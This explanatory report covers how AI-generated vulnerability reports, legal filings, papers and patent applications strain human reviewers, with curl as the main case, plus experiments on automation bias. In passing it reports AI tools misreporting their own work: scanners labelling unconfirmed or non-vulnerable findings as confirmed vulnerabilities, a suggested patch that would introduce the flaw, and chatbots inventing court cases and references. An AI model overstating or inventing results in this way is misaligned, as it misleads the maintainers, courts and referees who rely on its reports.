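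AI tools could already find real problems in curl when used well. In October 2025, the maintainers finished working through 809 possible issues that two specialised AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found. Stenberg (2025) wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* that about 15% were genuine problems, which the team had fixed. To make those roughly 120 fixes, the maintainers also had to deal with nearly 700 issues that led to no fix.

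The invented reports kept coming. In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve submissions through HackerOne, a website for reporting vulnerabilities, and confirmed none of them. Stenberg complained in his newsletter of 20 December that he seemed to have done nothing all week but handle security reports. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would stop paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 31 January.

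The reports changed in March. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that invented reports were no longer a problem. Between 15% and 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many more of the rest described ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reporters used AI, and reports arrived about twice as often as in 2025. In an informal poll, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

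Stenberg credits better AI tools for this, according to Elektroniktidningen, but the change also came after the bounty ended. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that by late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working days on these reports. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project. By mid-June there were eighteen, according to his newsletter.

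To rest, the maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, except those from customers with paid support contracts. They enjoyed the break and caught up on other work, but reports soon picked up again. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 fixes for a single release in October. He wrote in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. In April, he had predicted that it might publish closer to 50 that year.

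Stenberg gives these results for several groups of reports:

| Group | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, one week in December 2025 | 12 | 0 | not given | not given |
| Reports received in 2026 | more than one a day by May | 15–16% in April | about 43% on average | about 40% |
| Claude Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

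The "neither" figure for 2026 is the remainder after subtracting the other two shares, which cover slightly different periods. Stenberg gives no percentage for invented reports in these posts, but he wrote in the autumn that they had been "practically gone" since spring. Most of the 40% must therefore have been something else, such as duplicates or reports of behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. The three false findings in the Mythos scan were also documented behaviour. The scan had labelled all five of its findings "confirmed", and the curl team needed several hours to cut them to one.

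The November group came from a scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects and that curl had asked to join. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the 45 findings (91%) described a real problem, close to the rate of valid findings Anthropic publishes for its own programme. But the scanner had presented all 45 as vulnerabilities, and curl agreed on only five (11%).

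This low rate may not apply to other software. Specialists have audited curl for decades, so its remaining flaws tend to be minor. The project had also recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which lowers the rate even if the reports don't change. One of the 45 findings proposed replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it described.

### Why better reports can mean more checking

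A credible report takes a maintainer longer to handle than an invented one, which she can dismiss as soon as she finds that the function it names doesn't exist. She has to understand the reported fault, reproduce it, and decide whether an attacker could use it. If it is a vulnerability, she has to write a patch, identify the affected versions, and prepare an advisory. In his October talk, Stenberg put the time at "hours to days per issue". He said that higher-quality reports take more time, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw.

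Stenberg doesn't give separate times for each kind of report, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an invented report takes half an hour to dismiss, a credible one takes three hours to assess, and a confirmed vulnerability takes eight more hours to patch and announce.

| 100 reports | Hours dismissing | Hours assessing | Hours patching and announcing | Total | Hours per vulnerability |
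|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 invented, 20 credible, 5 of them vulnerabilities | 40 | 60 | 40 | 140 | 28 |
| 100 credible, 15 of them vulnerabilities | 0 | 300 | 120 | 420 | 28 |

The better reports triple the total work, although each vulnerability takes the same number of hours as before. If the number of reports also doubles, as it did at curl between 2025 and 2026, the total rises to 840 hours, six times the original. Fixing the ordinary bugs would add more hours. Users benefit because maintainers fix 30 vulnerabilities instead of five, but the maintainers have to find another 700 hours.

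This differs from Lijo's result that a more accurate AI model needs less checking, because Lijo's sound drafts need no further work once the reviewer accepts them, while sound vulnerability reports create the most work.

An example from the security company Contrast Security, which Stenberg quoted in his talk, shows the imbalance. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them, before fixing anything, would cost $128,000 in security engineers' time at half an hour per finding, or $768,000 at the three hours assumed above.

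Better reports can still be hard to read. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. Many include a way to trigger the fault, which used to take reporters a lot of work, and some propose a patch. In the November scan, a few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix herself. When Stenberg described the scan, 11 of the 41 real problems were still unfixed.

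### Many people finding the same flaw

Duplicate reports add checking work even when they are all accurate. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026 because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. He asked them to read the documentation and write a patch before reporting anything, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has begun requiring a working demonstration of each flaw.

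Duplicate reports can be hard to recognize because they may describe the same flaw through different symptoms, so a maintainer has to understand both before she can close one. Reporters can't check for duplicates beforehand if the project keeps earlier reports private. Ten reports of the same real flaw would score 100% accuracy on a measure that counts duplicates as valid, as Anthropic's does, even though nine of them only added work.

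Duplicate reports also weaken the case for keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed. Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, software that distributes web traffic, told other maintainers that reports of the same flaw can arrive several days in a row. He argues that an embargo is pointless when anyone with a widely available tool may find and publish the flaw the next day. An attacker could also find it with the same tool and wouldn't announce it.

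### Handling minor flaws in public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, and has kept only more serious ones private. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains that outsiders can now comment on a report, propose a fix or help write the advisory. He accepts that the work per report won't shrink, but hopes more people will share it. But attackers can also read about a minor flaw before most users have a fix. Over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so most reports to curl are now public from the start.

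curl has also started to reject more of the least plausible vulnerabilities. AI tools often find strange combinations of options that no real program would use, and every published vulnerability sets off work for security teams around the world. Rejecting a report doesn't always end the matter, however. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug involving web addresses that start with a dot, and decided that it was too unlikely to matter as a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the CVE catalogue. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026 before agreeing with it.

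When a report is serious, it matters that maintainers can set aside other work. On 15 September, an Anthropic employee using the company's scanner reported a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The report included a complete demonstration. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks, and shipped the fix on 14 October. If the report had arrived during the July break, the team would probably not have read it until August.

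A released patch protects only the people who install it. In 2026, a large American power company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's code library that a security scanner had flagged on its Windows computers. He couldn't, because another application had installed the file, and only whoever built that file could safely replace it. The flaws behind Anthropic's 629 patches count as fixed once maintainers release the patches, so many of them may still be open on the machines people use.

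## Can courts, journals and patent offices check what AI users submit?

curl's maintainers could refuse vulnerability reports for a month, but a court can't turn litigants away because its judges are behind. Courts, patent offices and scientific publishers accept work from almost anyone who follows their rules for submitting it. The submitter bears little of the cost of checking, and a judge, an examiner or a volunteer referee has to decide. As Naito points out, nothing ties the number of submissions to the number of people able to review them.

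Courts, journals and patent offices differ in who else has a reason to look for mistakes. In a lawsuit, the other side gains by exposing a false statement. A competitor may challenge a bad patent, though usually years after the grant. Referees for a journal or conference gain little from careful checking, which takes time away from writing their own papers.

### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, a passenger's lawyers in Mata v. Avianca, a federal case in New York, filed a brief that cited court decisions a chatbot had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts have since issued a growing number of decisions about invented citations, according to Naito.

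The growing number of court decisions about false citations reflects only filings in which somebody noticed the problem. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI and how many false citations nobody checked. The number may also be rising partly because judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for them.

In Mata, checking exposed the false cases before the court relied on them. Naito describes another lawsuit in which neither the filing lawyer nor the trial court noticed that cited cases did not exist, and the court relied on them in its order. An appeal court later vacated the order. The trial court's order was a false acceptance in the strict sense, because the invented cases had influenced a decision with legal force. A single case cannot show how often such failures happen.

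An invented case is the easiest kind of false citation to catch. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for the name and number in about a minute. Checking that a real case supports the argument takes much longer, because the reader has to find the relevant passage, separate the court's decision from its passing remarks, compare the facts, and make sure that no later decision has overruled it. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and each takes one minute to look up or 30 minutes to read properly. Confirming that they all exist takes 20 minutes, and confirming that they support the argument takes ten hours. A court could require every filing to be checked for invented cases without much difficulty, but many misleading citations would pass that check.

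Cao (2026) argues in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* that penalties keep lawyers checking. In this theory, a check is worthwhile when how well it distinguishes careful from careless work, multiplied by the stakes, exceeds its cost. Fines, public reprimands and damaged reputations raise the stakes for lawyers. Referees face no comparable penalty, and the volume of papers overwhelms them.

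The theory is plausible, but the evidence about lawyers is limited. Cao cites a sanction and an order requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI, both from 2023. These show that courts object to invented citations, but not that most lawyers now check for them. Courts are still issuing decisions about such citations, which suggests that some lawyers don't.

A fine alone may be a weak incentive to check AI-drafted briefs. Suppose one in a hundred contains an invented case, and somebody catches half of those. A $5,000 fine then averages $25 per brief, far less than a lawyer charges for an hour of checking. The rest of the incentive has to come from the risk to the lawyer's career, a risk that people who represent themselves don't face.

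### Submissions to arXiv doubled in two years

Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. The recent rate is well above the 10% to 27% that Naito assumed when calculating how soon review capacity would run out.

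These figures measure the amount of incoming work, not its quality. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, or one for every four or five papers. Moderators are volunteers who check that a paper is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards. They do not referee it, so a paper's appearance on arXiv is weak evidence that its results are right.

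Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools, which make some research tasks faster. The Insider reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the same two years, but AI research has also attracted more people and money. Submission counts don't show how much of the growth came from researchers writing faster and how much came from new researchers entering the field.

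Conferences face similar growth. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. That is an increase of 128%, although GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, describes it as more than 220%. The period begins two years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all of the growth.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers submitted 76,139 reviews, about four per reviewer and four per paper. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews entirely, or about 16,000. The estimate is uncertain because software that detects AI text makes mistakes, but it means that a paper with four reviews may have had fewer than four human readers.

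To protect human review, ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on every review. When both classed a review as fully AI-written, the organisers told the area chair, a senior volunteer who oversees the reviews of a group of papers. The area chair then had to judge whether the review was any good, which added to the human work of reviewing.

### Invented references that referees missed

An outsider can check whether the work cited in a research paper exists, which gives a rare chance to measure what referees let through. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 of the papers then under review and found at least one invented reference in 50 of them, or 17%. Three to five reviewers had already assessed each of those 50 papers, and most had missed the invented references.

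These papers had been submitted but not accepted, and most were likely to be rejected anyway. Only four of the 50 on GPTZero's list had an average rating of 6 or higher out of 10. The reviewers had missed the invented references but marked the papers down for other reasons.

The 17% probably doesn't apply to the whole conference either. ICLR's organisers checked all submissions and rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference. They rejected 779 papers for rule violations of all kinds, or 4% of submissions, whereas 17% would have been about 3,250 papers. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, some of which may also have contained invented references. Even so, invented references seem to have been more common in GPTZero's 300 papers than in submissions overall, which could easily happen if the 300 were not a random sample.

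A second GPTZero scan covered conference papers that had already passed review. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, examined 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, so how the papers were selected matters much less. They published a list of 100 invented references, each confirmed by a person, but give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed the same 100 references and counted 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted.

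Some of the references needed no expertise to spot. One listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another gave "Firstname Lastname". One paper contained 13 of the 100. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, so they evidently hadn't read the reference lists closely. Not all 100 are equally damning. One group of researchers replied that they had garbled a reference to a real article in their paper, and supplied the correct details.

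GPTZero sells the tool that found these references, and its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), who did not have that commercial interest, found more invented references in *Phantom References*, their audit of accepted papers from four conferences. They counted a reference only if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong, and ignored minor errors such as a wrong year. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, had at least two likely invented references.

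For NeurIPS that would be about 265 papers, five times GPTZero's count, even though a paper needed two suspect references to be included and GPTZero required only one. GPTZero's count is a minimum, because it found hundreds of suspect references but published only the 100 that a person had confirmed. Russinovich and colleagues' figure includes references that their software flagged as likely to be invented, some of which may have innocent explanations. The true share is probably between 1% and 5%, depending partly on how wrong an author list has to be before a reference counts as invented.

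Other audits cover more years and other fields. *GhostCite* (2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covered research on computing education, including papers from the field's main conference, SIGCSE TS. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers.

| Source | Papers examined | Papers affected | What counted |
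|---|---|---|---|
| Esau and colleagues | 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 | 50 (17%) | One or more, confirmed by a person |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 51 or 53 (1.1%) | One or more, confirmed by a person |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | About 5% | Two or more, judged likely |
| *GhostCite* | 56,381 from eight conferences, 2020–2025 | 604 (1.07%) | One or more invalid or invented |
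| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS 2026 | 7 (2.3%) | One or more, confirmed by a person |
| *Hallucination Detector* | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 1 in 277 (0.36%) | One or more |

Every row except the first covers accepted or published papers, so it estimates a residual error rate for this one kind of defect. None gives a miss rate, which would require knowing how many submissions with invented references the same referees had rejected.

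In the biomedical audit, the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with invented references, half of them from the most recent meeting. Biomedicine has the lowest rate in the table but the highest stakes, because doctors and the writers of clinical guidelines rely on its papers.

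### Does an invented reference make a paper wrong?

NeurIPS has argued that a false reference does not always mean the paper itself is unsound. In a statement quoted in *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a critical post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the organisers suggested that such an error might arise when an author gives an AI model a partial description of a real paper and asks it to format the reference.

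*GhostCite* found that 41.5% of 97 surveyed researchers paste in formatted references without checking them, according to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. Invented references are a warning sign because an author who didn't check whether a source exists may not have checked what the AI wrote about it, or about the experiment. According to GPTZero, NeurIPS's policy treats invented references as grounds for rejecting a paper, so under the conference's rules these papers were wrongly accepted, whether or not their results are correct.

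The opposite case, a paper with perfect references that adds nothing, is more troubling. Cao describes a surge in papers that use NHANES, a large US health survey, to test whether one factor is associated with one health outcome. The number published each year rose about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. A later study found hundreds of papers testing identical pairs of factor and outcome. Even when the data and references are real, a referee has to judge whether the association means anything and whether someone has already reported it, which reference checkers don't do.

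### Software finds suspects and people confirm them

Russinovich and colleagues' software checks references for about four cents per paper. At that price, scanning all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would have cost less than $900. But such software only lists suspect references, and people then have to check them.

Checking suspect citations can be slow. For *GhostCite*, 16 people spent about a month checking 2,530 of them. *Testing Our Foundations* checked 464 suspect references by hand and could confirm only 30, about one in 15, as invented. Most of the others contained ordinary mistakes. ICLR's software also flagged references to real papers, such as those whose non-English titles the authors had translated. At least three people reviewed every flagged ICLR paper before the organisers rejected it, and authors could appeal.

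This caution is reasonable because a false accusation of inventing sources could damage a researcher's career, while a false alarm in a code review wastes a few minutes. Human confirmation is therefore needed partly because of the penalty. If organisers returned the list to authors and asked for corrections instead, the authors would do most of the checking.

### What arXiv now limits

Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit up to two new papers to arXiv per calendar month. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. A separate limit, in place since 2024, allows three papers under consideration at once. The Insider explains that rejected papers count towards the monthly limit because moderators have already spent time on them, but papers that authors withdraw before publication do not. A paper with several authors counts only against the author who uploads it.

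Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If so, the limit applies to the right people, but it may not reduce total submissions by much. About 20,200 people submitting two papers each would match September's record, and a five-member research group can still upload ten papers a month by taking turns. The limit lowers what You and colleagues call verification pressure only if heavy submitters were causing much of it.

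In a blog post drafted with Claude's help, Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the rule. She argues that it lets volunteer moderators' available time determine how much research enters the scientific record, even though researchers using AI and automated laboratories can now get results in days instead of months. The limit could delay a productive researcher's good work, but without it the same moderators would have to read more papers in the same hours, and careful authors would wait behind careless ones. Monperrus would avoid this choice by having AI do the checking too, but that leaves open who is responsible for the AI's mistakes.

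arXiv has also introduced penalties. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). The scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, sets the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction from the AI to fill in the real numbers. Moderators can prove these faults quickly. An author who removes them and leaves a false result in place is much harder to catch.

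In October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. The Decoder notes that arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but had let moderators decide whether to admit them. The rule saves moderators time by shifting the checking to journals and conferences, whose referees are also short of time.

### The surge at the Japan Patent Office

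In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito cites a report in the trade publication Nikkei xTECH that linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The explanation is plausible because patent applications are long and formulaic, and AI can make them much cheaper to write.

The monthly total doesn't establish that AI was behind the increase, though. November's figure must have been about 30,400, so there were roughly 52,000 more applications in December. Companies usually adopt a new tool at different times, which would produce a gradual rise. A jump within one month looks more like a few large applicants deciding to file in bulk, or applicants responding to a deadline. AI could still have written those applications, which would explain how the companies managed to file so many, but not why they filed them in December.

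If AI had made drafting cheaper across the economy, the extra applications would come from many companies, and filings would stay high in the following months. If a few companies had filed in bulk, they would account for most of the increase. A comparison with December 2024 would show how much of the rise happens every year. Without this information, AI is only a plausible explanation for the increase.

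The Japanese office examines an application only if someone requests it within three years of filing and pays 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen for each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent would protect). The 52,000 extra applications may therefore lead to fewer than 52,000 extra examinations. If each had ten claims, examining them all would cost the applicants more than nine billion yen, and applicants may abandon many before examination. The surge is a sign of possible future workload, not evidence that examiners have granted bad patents.

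### What US examiners did with less time

Evidence on what happens when patent examiners run short of time predates generative AI. The finding mentioned earlier, that examiners search less and grant more patents, and weaker ones, after promotion, comes from a 2017 study by the legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. They followed individual examiners at the US patent office through a series of promotions. The office expects senior examiners to work faster, so it gave them fewer hours per application after each promotion.

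Following the same examiners over time matters because a difference between promoted examiners and others might only show that lenient examiners are promoted more often. Experience is harder to rule out, since examiners have also been in the job longer by the time they are promoted. But experience accumulates gradually, whereas the hours change at promotion, so a sudden change in behaviour at that point suggests that the hours are the cause.

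A patent office that tracks only the average validity of its patents could underestimate the effect of rushing examiners, because a small fall in the average can mean that most of the extra patents are invalid. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an examiner with enough time grants 60 of 100 applications, and 54 of those patents are valid. With less time she grants the same 60 and six more, and 56 of the 66 are valid. Average validity falls from 90% to about 85%, but four of the six additional patents are invalid.

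The study links workload to false acceptance more directly than the figures from Japan or arXiv do, because it measures both the time examiners were allowed and the decisions they then made. It applies to AI only if a rise in applications reduces the time examiners spend on each one. A patent office can avoid that by letting its backlog grow, but then inventors and their competitors wait longer to learn who owns what.

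## How often do reviewers accept AI output that is wrong?

The patent study linked reviewers' time to the quality of what they accepted. Most workplaces can't do this because their records contain only the errors that somebody found. For example, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and reports that in live pilots, clinicians edited nearly every draft they sent. This edit rate doesn't show how many errors they missed, since a doctor can rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong dose unchanged.

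To measure how often reviewers miss errors, researchers need an independent way to know which outputs are wrong. They usually plant the errors themselves, either in a draft or in advice that the reviewer may consult while writing her own answer. In both cases, she has to notice that fluent text is wrong.

### Physicians with faulty advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The protocol is in *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual sources. Half the physicians received advice without errors. For the other half,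 the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given partly wrong advice. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference in that score was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7).

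These averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If those physicians did as well as the control group on the three sound cases, they were right on about 62% of the three faulty ones, since 76.1 is the average of 90.5 and 61.7. They would then have put a wrong diagnosis first in the other 38%. Some of those diagnoses would have been wrong even without the bad advice, so 38% is an upper estimate of how often the physicians accepted the error. But NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who did was presumably larger, because the rest never saw the bad advice.

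The trial had no comparison group without AI advice, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. The control group may have done well partly because its advice was good. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline. The paper reports that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, but this probably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

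People also have trouble telling whether AI has helped them, even when they know it changed their minds. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26, and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same.

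Reviewers can also reject AI output that is correct. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. Those physicians evidently failed to use much of its good advice. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero, so a low miss rate means little unless the reviewer also accepts sound work.

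### Right and wrong suggestions on mammograms

An experiment with radiologists lets us compare both kinds of mistake. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

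| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists agreed with correct suggestions 79.7% of the time and gave a wrong rating after 80.2% of wrong ones. If most of those wrong ratings were the suggested ones, these radiologists followed right and wrong suggestions about equally often, so their review added almost nothing. The most experienced radiologists agreed with correct suggestions about as often, but gave a wrong rating after only 54.5% of wrong ones. Experience seems to have made them better at telling good suggestions from bad without making them more suspicious in general.

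Even so, more than half of the most experienced group's ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues compared ratings made with correct suggestions to ratings made with wrong ones, so some of the errors could have happened without any suggestion. The suggestions also didn't come from a real AI, and the study deliberately built trust by giving ten correct ones in a row. On the other hand, a hospital's AI tool may be right far more than ten times in a row before it makes a mistake.

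### Consultants who finished sooner and were wrong more often

The physician and mammogram experiments say little about time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with management consultants, described earlier, recorded both time and accuracy, and it had a group without AI. They first released the results in 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. These are the figures as Lijo gives them, with the time per correct answer added:

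| Group | Correct answers | Minutes per task | Minutes per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 | 43.7 |

The consultants with AI and prompt training saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred tasks, so they saved time overall only if each extra wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to find and correct. For the group with GPT-4 alone, the limit is 49 minutes (6.8 ÷ 0.139). If each wrong answer takes a client two hours to find and correct, the consultants with prompt training save 1,150 minutes over a hundred tasks, but their extra wrong answers take up 2,940.

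The time per correct answer is almost the same in all three groups. Even if someone could instantly identify and discard the wrong answers, AI would save less than a minute per correct one. On this task, the consultants with AI mostly produced more answers per hour, and most of the extra ones were wrong.

The consultants who had been introduced to prompting were less accurate than those who had not. The introduction may have made them more confident, or they may have handed more of the task to the AI. Like the result of the physicians' 20-hour course, this result gives reason to doubt that general AI training is enough to prevent people from accepting AI's mistakes.

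The task looked like ordinary consulting work, but GPT-4 handled it badly. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI were about 25% faster and their work scored at least 30% higher. The 60% is therefore not a typical accuracy rate, and a current model might well solve the task. The experiment is still evidence that many professionals didn't notice when they had moved from work the AI did well to work it did badly.

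### Checking less because the tool is trusted

The consultants' results look like over-trust, which in Lijo's theory makes people faster and less accurate. But Lijo points out that people who judged the AI's reliability correctly might also have checked very little, because a wrong answer in an experiment does little harm. Researchers can separate the two explanations only by controlling what reviewers believe about the tool.

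Lijo tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, instead of a person. Each draft it reviewed was a short brief on three companies, with nine figures taken from their quarterly accounts. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with swapped digits. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole draft took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 ÷ 600).

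In the main test, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) contained an error. Lijo had the same drafts reviewed under three sets of instructions:

| Error rate given to the reviewer | Reviews without any lookup | Wrong briefs after review | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, which was true | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% | 29 of 40 | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 75% |
| 3%, with a warning to treat the claim as unverified | at least 26 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 58% |

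The false figure reduced checking time by about 21 minutes per draft. But it also led to more missed errors, which took 135 minutes per draft at 600 minutes per missed error, more than six times the time saved.

In the 16 reviews where the reviewer missed an error, it had never looked up a line that exposed it. In all 20 reviews where it did look up such a line, it corrected the error. Trust therefore made the reviewer look up fewer lines, but had no visible effect on how it judged the lines it read. The warning helped little. In 26 reviews, the reviewer wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

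A reviewer that believed the error rate was 3% had good reason to skip the full check, because a full check was only worthwhile above 4.5%. It missed errors because it had been given false information about the drafts. Reviewers in a workplace could get similarly false information from a vendor's accuracy claims. In a separate test with truthful error rates, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews when the rate was 2%. It checked every line in about half of reviews at 5%, and in all of them at 10% and above.

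The experiment tested one AI model and no people. The model's instructions stated the penalty for each error, and it did the arithmetic. A doctor usually has only an impression of how often the software is wrong, and she may skim a draft rather than skip the check altogether. The study was also too small to reliably detect anything but large effects.

The evidence that people check less is more indirect. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes a conclusion by Skitka and colleagues about automation in aviation, that automated cues appear to make people less likely to look for other information or to think through all the information they have. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to a tool more when its output is harder to check independently. So a reviewer may accept a draft because it is hard to check, even if she doesn't much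 trust the AI. Lack of time can have the same effect. The NeurIPS referees who passed a reference to a work by "John Doe and Jane Smith" presumably never looked at it.

A follow-up trial tested whether physicians can reject bad advice when something draws their attention to it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three of them. One group was told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and, for each case, saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the judgment of three other AI models.

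That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so at least some of the failures to reject bad advice were avoidable. The ratings may have led physicians to examine doubtful advice more closely, or physicians may have rejected advice with a red light without looking any harder, because the light meant the advice was probably wrong.

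### Missing errors because they are rare

A reviewer can look carefully and still miss an error because she so rarely sees one. Lijo cites a 2005 *Nature* paper on this effect, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. This can happen without any trust in a machine. An airport screener has no particular reason to trust passengers, but after thousands of harmless bags she may stop each search a little sooner.

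Searching a picture for an object is different from reading a clinical note, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in text. The experiments with doctors and with Lijo's AI reviewer can't settle this, because errors were common in them. Half of the cases in the physicians' trials had faulty advice, and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong. Lijo's test with truthful information included low error rates, but the drafts at 2% happened to contain no errors, and those at 5% contained only one.

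Testing how reviewers handle rare errors takes a lot of work. Suppose a researcher wants to see how reviewers handle 50 errors, and each draft takes six minutes to review. If half the drafts are wrong, she needs 100 drafts and ten hours of reviewing. If 1% are wrong, she needs 5,000 drafts and 500 hours. Researchers therefore tend to use high error rates, so their studies don't show how reviewers perform when errors are rare.

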